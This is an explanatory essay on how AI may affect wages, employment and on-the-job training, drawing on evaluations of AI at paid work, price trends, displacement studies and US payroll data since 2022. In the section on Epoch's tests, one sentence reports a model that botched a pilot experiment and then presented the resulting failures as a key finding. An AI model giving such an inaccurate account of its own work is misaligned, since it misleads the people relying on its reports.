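A minimum wage can turn a fall in pay into a loss of jobs. Suppose AI improves at customer support faster than at other work, and the cost of having it do an hour's worth of a person's support work falls from $12 to $6. Without a minimum wage, pay for support staff falls to $6 an hour. With a minimum of $10, employers switch to AI and the jobs disappear. The staff can still find work elsewhere if they have another skill that would cost more than $10 an hour to replicate with AI.

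The costs of employing someone, beyond their wage, can also make it unprofitable to hire them at any wage. In Restrepo's model, workers need no manager, insurance or training, so there is always some positive wage at which it pays to hire them. If those things cost $7 an hour and AI can do the same work for $6, an employer would not hire a person even at a wage of zero.

Other people would stop working by choice. At $6 an hour, a 35-hour week pays $210. Someone who loses $180 a week in benefits by taking that job is only $30 better off, less than a dollar an hour, and bus fares could use that up. But a person with no benefits or savings might respond to the same pay cut by taking a second job. Lower wages can therefore reduce employment or increase it, depending on what else people have to live on.

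People can also work less if they have other income. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns. If every household received $40,000 a year this way, many people would retire early or go part-time even at today's wages. Labour-force participation might then fall by ten percentage points while most people were better off. It could fall just as far if employers no longer wanted to hire anyone at the minimum wage. Employment figures alone would not distinguish the two cases, so a government would also need to know how household incomes and the wages on offer had changed.

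### How much work AI can do now

This argument depends on AI becoming able to do nearly all work at a cost competitive with human wages. Experts disagree widely about whether and when this will happen. Several organisations have started testing AI on tasks people are paid to do, which provides better evidence than exam-style benchmarks.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. They say this does not put AI 65% of the way to automating the work. The models did well on clearly defined parts, such as coding, and worse where the work required judgement. One model set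 up a pilot experiment so badly that 22% of its runs returned no answer, and then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmark scores are evidently a poor guide to how models differ on these tasks. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score also rose by 17 points in about a month.

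The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate has risen from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. Fable 5 achieved the higher rate, and Anthropic has since replaced it. The projects that AI fails at are not the ones that take people longest. Models finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or playtest a live video game, which skilled people do quickly.

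These tests help show which tasks an employer could hand over today. They are less useful for predicting jobs, partly because the effect on a worker can change abruptly when quality passes a threshold. An AI draft that meets 80% of the criteria still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. Once most drafts are acceptable, that person's time on the task may fall to almost nothing. This has already happened with making basic charts, a task Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this work.

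The tests also leave out most of what determines employment. Employees often have to find out what the client wants, whereas a freelance project comes with a written brief and the necessary files. A success rate doesn't measure how many more animations people would buy if they became cheap, or what new work might follow. The models of permanent decline depend on the tasks AI learns to do last, but the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% shows only that AI is improving quickly on the projects that are easiest for it. To find out whether there are projects AI still can't do as it improves, researchers would have to keep testing the ones that every model fails.

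### Whether AI is cheaper than people

In Restrepo's formula, wages depend on what it costs AI to do a task, not only on whether AI can do it. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If the model had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, plus the cost of sorting the good results from the bad. With the same budget and a success rate of 80%, each would cost under $190 before sorting. Checking the results is also a significant cost. When the Center tried replacing its human judges with an AI system, the measured success rate of one new model nearly tripled.

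The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, quotes an example in which the cost of answering a difficult science question fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing.

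*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. List prices per token (the small chunk of text by which AI companies charge), adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall in the last six months. Roodman's estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, which suits a firm with a simple task that older models could already do. Zhu's index covers all models on sale, including the expensive new ones that a firm needs for harder work. The cost of a completed task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Zhu could not establish any decline in that cost, though the data cover too few models to test Roodman's result.

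Evidence on what firms spend is rarer. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used records from the payments company Ramp to compare firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that had not. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, spending on AI rose by 3 cents for every dollar that spending on freelancers fell, and in the next group it rose by 30 cents. Both figures probably understate the cost of replacing a freelancer, because they include only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic, not the time of employees who now do the work with AI. Stevens also warns that the first group was already spending unusually large amounts on freelancers in late 2021, so some of the later fall may have other causes. Even so, AI seems to be much cheaper than freelancers for some tasks, and firms can end a freelance contract far more easily than they can reorganise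 a department.

Thompson and colleagues expect cost to delay automation for a long time elsewhere. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They add that the price of compute may fall more slowly because improvements in chip performance per dollar have slowed. One of their examples of how much compute some abilities might require, a best AI score of 16% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, is now out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The cost argument still holds where the AI model is a small part of the expense. For example, a shop that tracks its stock by camera has to pay for installation and maintenance, which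 a cheaper model does little to reduce.

The supply of compute limits how many workers AI could replace at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist. This figure is an upper bound and assumes the agents run on cheap models, which can do less of the work than the models Epoch tested.

Physical work is the largest gap in the evidence. Restrepo assumes that computers will be able to control whatever machines a job requires, but none of the tests or prices above covers that. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) judges the newest models to be almost AGI, but only for intellectual tasks on a computer, and notes that using a computer is one task among many in most jobs. If robots stayed expensive while AI took over office work, people who lost office jobs would compete for work in care, construction and repair. Their pay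 would depend on how fast demand for that work grew. To judge how long that work would remain open to them, one would need to know the cost of an hour of robot plumbing in an ordinary house, including energy, breakdowns and supervision, and how quickly that cost is falling.

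## The case that the lasting harm comes from interrupted careers

On this view, AI does its lasting harm to particular people, such as experienced workers who lose a job and cannot find another that pays as well, or young people who never get the junior job in which earlier generations learned their trade. Both can happen while total employment recovers fully. If an economy loses 100,000 support jobs and gains 100,000 in care and construction, the total stays the same even if most of the former support staff never again earn what they used to. The historical record of recovery is therefore no evidence against either kind of harm.

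### The long-run cost of losing a job

Most of the evidence on experienced workers comes from mass layoffs. Researchers use government earnings records to find people who had worked at a firm for several years when it shed much of its staff, then compare their later earnings with those of similar people who kept their jobs. A firm in trouble lets good workers go along with bad ones, so the comparison is less likely to confuse the effect of losing a job with the effect of being bad at it. Labour economists call the laid-off workers "displaced" whatever the reason for the layoff, so the term does not imply that a machine took over their tasks.

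Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, found that long-serving workers who left distressed firms in Pennsylvania lost an average of 25% of their earnings per year over the long term. The losses varied only slightly with age and sex, and more with the local labour market and the worker's former industry. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* found a smaller long-term loss in Connecticut, where earnings were down more than 30% at first and as much as 15% six years later. In both states the losses fell mainly on people who claimed unemployment insurance. An unusually large share of the Pennsylvania workers did so, so the 25% figure is probably too high for a typical mass layoff.

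Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to estimate how much men under 50 lost in a mass layoff after at least three years in the job (NBER, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*). Over the following 20 years, these men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Both totals discount future losses by 5% a year. They are equivalent to losing about 11% and 22% of former pay in each of the 20 years.

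The lower figure may not be the relevant one, even with US unemployment at 4%. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* attributes the extra cost of a recession to employers in skilled occupations raising their hiring standards. If AI cut hiring in a single occupation, people laid off from it could face the same high standards while national unemployment stayed low.

The damage may go beyond pay. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) matched the earnings histories of Pennsylvania men to death records from 1980 to 2006 and found evidence that laid-off workers can have higher mortality.

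These estimates could be too high for AI, because employers can shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who leave, and many support workers have been in their jobs for less than three years. Brookings also points out that office and clerical jobs, many of them highly exposed to AI, are not especially concentrated in particular places, so people who lose one may find other work nearby. But the estimates could also be too low. A steelworker whose plant closed might find another plant that was hiring, whereas if AI takes over an occupation's tasks at every employer, the skills lose their value everywhere.

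### What happened to the telephone operators

AT&T's mechanical switches eliminated most telephone operator jobs, one city at a time. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied 2,846 US cities with up to 100,000 inhabitants, 261 of which had adopted mechanical switching by 1940. They linked census records through family trees on the genealogy platform FamilySearch so that they could follow women who changed their surnames at marriage. They compared operators with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, then compared that difference between cities that had adopted mechanical switching and cities that had not.

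Ten years on, operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third from the usual rate. The drop is small in percentage points because most young women left the switchboard within a decade anyway. Women over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of it, lost the most and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who still had a job, the switch left them in occupations that paid about 5% less. The census recorded no incomes before 1940, so this figure is based on the typical pay of each occupation and excludes any cut in a woman's own wage. A government survey at the time traced 78 operators a year after they had lost their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, and 33 worked in other industries, many after a spell of unemployment and for less money.

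Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mostly hired, the share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with a job of any kind did not measurably change. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. The youngest did somewhat worse, since the jobs held by 16- to 20-year-olds paid about 2% less than before.

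Feigenbaum and Gross think the recovery came from employers finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper phone calls do not explain the recovery, because telephone rates usually went up after a city switched.

The 95% confidence interval for the change in later cohorts' employment rate runs from about −0.8 to +0.9 percentage points, so this estimate alone does not rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. The growth in secretarial and restaurant work makes such a fall unlikely. However, young women's employment did fall after the switch in cities where the Great Depression hit hardest. The switch removed only about 2% of young women's jobs, a much smaller share of work than AI could affect.

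So far, the measured employment gap under AI is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed US occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them. The telephone study is only partly reassuring about this group. A girl who could not get a switchboard job in 1930 could earn a similar wage by typing, but a law graduate who cannot get a job reviewing contracts may lose the way to become a senior lawyer as well as the wage.

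### Why a firm may stop training

Firms hire junior lawyers both to review contracts now and to become experienced lawyers later. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* that senior people in many white-collar occupations learned their judgement by doing entry-level tasks. If AI does those tasks, a firm can save money now by hiring fewer juniors, but it will have fewer experienced people in ten years.

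Even a firm that foresees this often won't train people. The economist Gary Becker explained that most professional skills are just as useful to a rival, which can wait until someone else has paid for the training and then offer a higher salary. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes how firms got around this by paying juniors less than their work was worth and using the difference to fund their training. For example, a law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour.

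Suppose training a junior takes two years and uses $60,000 of senior staff's time. The junior earns $50,000 a year and does routine work worth $90,000 a year, so the firm gains $80,000 before training costs and comes out ahead even if she then leaves. Then AI becomes able to do much of that work cheaply, and the value of her work falls to $60,000 a year. The firm now gains only $20,000 before training costs, which leaves it $40,000 short. If training would raise her pay by $40,000 a year for the rest of her career, she would be willing to cover the shortfall. But she has no savings, and a bank won't lend her the money because it cannot repossess her skills if she defaults. So the firm does not train her, though both could have gained.

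### How much AI the bargain can survive

Garicano and Luis Rayo model this exchange in *Training in the Age of AI*. Because the junior can offer only work in return, the senior teaches gradually and benefits from that work in the meantime. AI does the simplest tasks, so a junior must know more before becoming useful. It can also make a fully trained person more productive, so there is more to teach and more to gain from teaching it.

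The result depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is certain to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, further advances in AI can make the whole career path collapse.

A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained junior produces X a year, people discount future income at a rate r, and the junior works unpaid until the training ends. With T years to go, a junior who can already produce y a year could walk out and earn y. She stays only if finishing is worth at least as much, which requires

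y ≤ X × e^(−rT)

The longer the training, the less the senior can teach at the start. If the senior teaches as fast as this limit allows, the work collected over the training is worth T × X × e^(−rT) today. This is largest when T = 1/r, or five years at a discount rate of 20%. The junior then starts at X/e, about 37% of her final output. As long as AI alone can produce less than that, it does not affect the training. Once AI can produce more, the junior has to start at a higher level, so the senior has less to teach and collects less work in return.

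For example, if AI alone produces legal work worth $50 an hour and a trained lawyer using AI produces $150, the ratio is 3 and training is safe. If these figures later rise to $100 and $200, the lawyer is more productive but the ratio falls to 2. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo calls this a race between the two effects. A firm could measure the ratio for its own staff, and it would probably differ greatly between fields such as surgery and bookkeeping.

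### When juniors have jobs but learn less

The damage can occur even if the number of entry-level jobs does not fall. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which every novice has a job throughout. Each novice works for one expert, picks up that expert's skill and becomes an expert in the next period. The best experts take on several novices each, so their methods spread. When machines take over some routine tasks, each expert needs fewer novices, and some novices who would have worked for the best experts learn from weaker ones instead.

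In the model, output grows by a factor of n^θ per period, where n is the number of novices each expert employs and θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. Ide's numerical example sets θ at 0.5 and assumes automation cuts n from 1.7 to 1.2. Output jumps when automation is introduced, but growth per period falls from 30% to 10%.

| Periods after automation | Output compared with no automation |
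|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

The example's discount rate suggests that each period lasts about ten years, so the loss would take three decades to appear. These numbers are illustrative, and the model makes the strong assumption that a novice ends up exactly as good as her mentor. Still, the model shows how an economy could do very well for a generation while its stock of expertise grew too slowly.

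In this model, experts automate too much because novices can offer a good mentor only their labour in return for training. Juniors at the most sought-after firms already work very long hours for their pay, and their wages cannot fall below zero. A leading banker who replaces two analysts with software therefore has no reason to consider what those analysts would have learned or later taught others.

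Afrouzi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that juniors lack money. In their model, each firm is too small to affect how much people in its industry learn, so it ignores its own contribution. Where learning on the job matters enough, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, plenty of skilled managers use AI to create new tasks from which juniors learn. In the other, firms automate most junior work and few people become skilled. Cheaper AI improves the first state and worsens the second. Profits are about the same in both, so shareholders would have little reason to notice which one they were in.

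Automation can also help people learn. If AI reduces the time an expert spends supervising each project, the expert can run more projects and may take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better. The effect also depends on which tasks are automated first, since juniors lose no training when AI takes over tasks that taught them nothing.

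### What could replace the lost training

Universities could teach students enough that they start work more capable than AI. Rayo favours this and suggests focusing on general principles that help people direct AI and judge its output. But much of what juniors learn at work is hard to put into words. Ide cites a study of a large US company in which young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. A course cannot easily reproduce that kind of learning, and a longer education moves the cost of training from firms to students and taxpayers.

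AI could do some of the teaching itself, because it can offer examples and guidance at any hour. However, doing a task well with AI is different from learning to do it. Afrouzi and colleagues cite a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people assigned to use AI gained less of the skill they would need to advance. This result is a reason for caution about using AI to get work done, but a system designed to teach might do better.

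Higher starting pay is a less promising substitute. In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, juniors earn more in the state with little learning, but their expected lifetime welfare is lower. A higher starting wage also makes training less profitable for firms. Letting juniors agree to lower pay for some years after their training would help more, though such a contract ties them to one employer.

People who miss out on a good first job might also catch up later, though the nearest evidence, which comes from recessions, is not very encouraging. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* describes findings that people who enter the labour market in a recession have persistently lower earnings. Ide cites research in which economists who finished their doctorates in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. Ide also cites Spanish data in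 which starting at a larger employer raised later earnings.

How quickly the pay gap closes matters more than its initial size. If someone starts on 10% less than an otherwise identical person who entered in a good year, the total loss over a 40-year career is about 0.7 years' pay if the gap halves every five years, and four years' pay if it never closes. After a recession, employers advertise the same junior jobs again, and people who started badly can move into them. If AI has permanently taken over those jobs, the openings may not return, so recovery rates from past recessions could overstate how quickly these workers would catch up.

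No study could yet have followed a cohort that entered AI-exposed work after 2022 into mid-career. Its first members have been working for about four years, and someone who started at 22 in 2023 will not turn 40 until 2041. Little is known even about their second jobs. Ide notes that the existing data do not track where the affected juniors went, although press reports suggest that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. A count of young people in work does not distinguish a graduate at such a firm from one at a leading firm, even if they are learning different things.

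## What employment records show since 2022

US employment records now cover more than three and a half years since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They show no large loss of jobs across the economy, but employers are hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how big the drop in hiring is and how much of it AI caused.

### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

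The most detailed records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a set of firms that appeared in ADP's data every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

Across all ages, employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

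Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of young people's exposed jobs have disappeared. The exposed occupations employed 57% of young workers at the start, so the two changes almost cancelled out, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by 1.9%. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

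This gap came from differences in hiring, not from dismissals. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base pay hardly diverged, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user delegates a task or works on it with the model, and the study compared occupations on both measures. In occupations where the share of delegating conversations was one standard deviation higher, employment growth since 2022 was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, with no clear difference among older workers. Working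 with the model showed no such pattern, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that contrast. It is still a correlation, and tasks that are easy to delegate to Claude may also be easy to delegate to a contractor abroad.

### Education and the choice of firms

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI, partly because exposed occupations employ many more graduates. No occupation in the least exposed group has a graduate share above 35%. Young people's employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. When the researchers also accounted for each occupation's share of graduates, the difference halved to 9 points and was only weakly significant. When they added interest rates and remote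 work, it was 8 points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

Which figure is closer to the effect of AI depends on why graduates are struggling. If school and university closures during the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, the lower figure, which accounts for education, is better because the higher one includes the effect of the closures. But AI may be a good substitute for the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case accounting for education would remove part of AI's effect. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so education cannot explain all of it.

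The ADP sample also leans towards large firms and exposed occupations, and it excludes firms that opened or closed during the period. To see how much this matters, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar comparison for 2022 to 2024 on the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in the survey. The survey estimate's confidence interval ran from a 5.5-point shortfall for the most exposed occupations to a 1.1-point advantage.

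The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did 7 points worse in the ADP data and 25 points better in the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey to reflect immigration, which may explain part of the discrepancy. For now, there is good evidence of a large gap at banks, law firms and software companies, but little basis for applying the 19% figure to all young American workers.

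### Hiring and job finding in government data

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, uses administrative records that link employers with their employees, which avoids the problem of ADP's customer list. Tucker compares industries within states rather than occupations. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring, and the pattern appears across most sectors. By early 2025, firms' hiring relative to the number of young people they employed was back close to its old rate, but only because they employed fewer young people.

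In Tucker's data, hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT appeared. This timing makes it hard to attribute the whole fall to AI, since few firms could have reorganised junior work around a chatbot within weeks, though some may have held back hiring in anticipation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised a similar doubt about their own early figures in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Once they allowed for changes affecting each firm as a whole, such as a fall in its sales, the decline in employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs became significant only in 2024. They think other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline.

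Unemployment data also point to slower hiring. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations are not losing jobs faster, but they are taking longer to find new ones. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, also found larger falls in job finding in highly exposed occupations. Across the labour market, they found the steepest falls among people with stable employment histories, so it is not only new workers who are finding it harder to get jobs.

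The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, traces the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs mainly to fewer people moving into these jobs directly from outside the workforce. Layoffs and slow job finding by the unemployed play little part. This is compatible with Kaymak's result. A student who accepts an offer before graduating goes from outside the workforce into a job without being unemployed, so this flow shrinks if firms make fewer such offers. Government surveys also classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no occupation in the data and does not appear in a comparison of unemployment by exposure.

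Some layoffs may be occurring too. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to track AI-related job loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from the same team that college-educated workers exposed to AI in California have had higher layoff rates. Nationally, college graduates are still less likely than others to be among the long-term unemployed, but that advantage is shrinking, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026). The long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025.

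### Studies that find little or nothing

Several analyses find no effect on employment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used data through August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They reasoned that 2026 might be the first year in which firms used AI enough to affect a graduating class. Graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared summers only with other summers. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in 2026, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly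 either.

Fairlie and Wu's comparison of 2026 with the previous four years is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduates' job prospects in the summer of 2026. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline since 2023, because three of the four earlier summers came after ChatGPT's release. If prospects had already worsened by 2024, the baseline would already include much of the decline. Graduates' unemployment was already high in early 2026, at 5.6% according to SIEPR.

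In its latest analysis, published on 14 October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that the mix of occupations had shifted with AI's arrival (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). These results fit the ADP figures for workers of all ages. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large change among them barely affects an occupation's total.

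The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank, considers weak hiring across the economy a major cause of graduates' difficulties. In *Class of 2026* (2026), it also reports that high-tech industries have not had large job losses from AI. But only about one in ten college-educated workers has a job in those industries, and a bank or an insurer can stop hiring junior analysts without affecting high-tech employment. In a companion analysis of occupations, EPI concludes that graduates' greater exposure to AI does not appear to be causing their difficulties.

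Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, report nearly the reverse of the payroll study. Across 321 occupations up to 2025, they found that real wages grew more slowly where people use AI most, especially among low earners, but found no detectable effect on employment. The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, because Edlich and Slok did not analyse young workers separately, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slightly slower pay growth in exposed jobs among people who stayed with the same employer.

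### The count of missing white-collar jobs

The largest figure in the debate comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its pre-pandemic path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that firms never hired the missing workers. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it was almost unchanged.

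The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million shortfall is an estimate that assumes the trend of 2005 to 2019 would have continued. White-collar employment would then have reached about 33.4 million instead of 31.9 million, a difference of 4.5% over roughly seven years. Something other than AI, such as slower growth of the workforce, could account for the whole shortfall if it reduced annual growth in these jobs by about 0.7 percentage points from the pre-pandemic rate. The researchers say that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

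### How the results can differ without contradicting each other

Most of the disagreement comes from what each study measured and whom it compared.

| Study | Whose employment | Outcome | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22–25 at ADP's customers | Number of jobs | Less exposed occupations |
| Tucker | Ages 22–24 | Jobs and hires | Less exposed industries |
| Kaymak | People in exposed occupations | Unemployment and time to find a job | Less exposed occupations |
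| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22–25 | Unemployment rate | Older graduates, young non-graduates, earlier summers |
| Edlich and Slok | Workers in 321 occupations | Wages and jobs | Occupations that use AI less |

The choice of outcome measure matters most, because the same job losses can produce very different figures. Imagine 100 young people, of whom 50 have exposed jobs, 45 have other jobs and 5 are unemployed. Five exposed jobs then disappear. Of the five people who would have held them, three take other jobs, one goes back to university and one becomes unemployed. Exposed employment falls by 10% and other employment rises by 7%, so the gap, calculated as in the payroll study, is 16%. Unemployment rises from 5% to 6%, a change that a household survey could easily miss, and total employment falls by 2%.

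Comparisons between groups can also understate AI's effect if AI harms the comparison group too. If AI makes it harder for graduates of every age to find work, comparing young graduates with older ones shows only the additional harm to the young. If graduates then take jobs in shops and restaurants, they compete with young people without degrees, so comparing those two groups also understates the harm.

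Brookings notes that the Current Population Survey, a household survey, is much smaller than the ADP data, so its results are noisy when a narrow age group is divided by exposure to AI. ADP's sample is large but unrepresentative. Tucker's records have broad coverage but identify workers' industries, not their occupations, so a software engineer and a receptionist at the same firm count as equally exposed.

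The estimated fall in young people's employment also depends on the starting date, because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed group has fallen relative to the least exposed by about 30 percentage points since the mid-2020 peak, about 18 points since November 2022, and about 17 points compared with 2018–19. The last two baselines give similar results, but a study that started in 2020 or 2021 would find a much larger fall.

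### Other explanations for the fall in junior hiring

Iscenko and Millet (2026) challenge the view that AI explains the payroll study's findings. According to Brookings' summary, they found that job advertisements fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and fits the rise in interest rates better. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared.

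Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations more exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. The reverse would have to be true for rates to explain the gap between occupations. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Accounting for this sensitivity left their 18-point estimate unchanged, and the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell. Their measure of sensitivity is imperfect because it comes from the years before 2020, mostly reflects goods-producing industries, and does not distinguish young workers from old. Tucker, using a different method, concluded that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young employment by mid-2025, but not the sudden drop in hiring. Interest rates may have contributed to the early decline, but they are a poor explanation for what has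 happened since.

Pandemic overhiring has a similar weakness as an explanation. Technology firms and other white-collar employers hired heavily in 2020 and 2021, so some later decline in employment was to be expected. But by November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to their pre-pandemic position relative to other workers, and a simple correction would have ended there. The result also barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly when they exclude technology firms.

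A subtler version is that firms hired many young workers who then stayed, leaving no vacancies for the next intake. Exposed occupations should then have unusually many workers in their late twenties now. In the ADP data, however, employment at ages 26 to 30 has grown, if anything, slightly more slowly in exposed occupations than in others.

Remote work has stronger support as an explanation. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York identified it in a study as the main cause of higher unemployment among recent graduates, because it has made businesses more reluctant to hire inexperienced people, the Associated Press reported in *Young and unemployed?* (2026). Beginners learn less from experienced colleagues who work from home, so a firm may prefer to hire people who already know the job. The software company IntuitionLabs quotes the bank's estimate that remote work can explain 64% of the increase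 in young graduates' unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to the availability of remote work in their occupations.

Remote work and AI exposure are hard to separate because most jobs that people can do from home are done on a computer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Lambert and Schindler found a much weaker link between AI exposure and junior hiring after accounting for remote work, using online professional profiles and job advertisements. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data, the link remained. In their main comparison, accounting for remote work reduced the gap from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth among young workers in more exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

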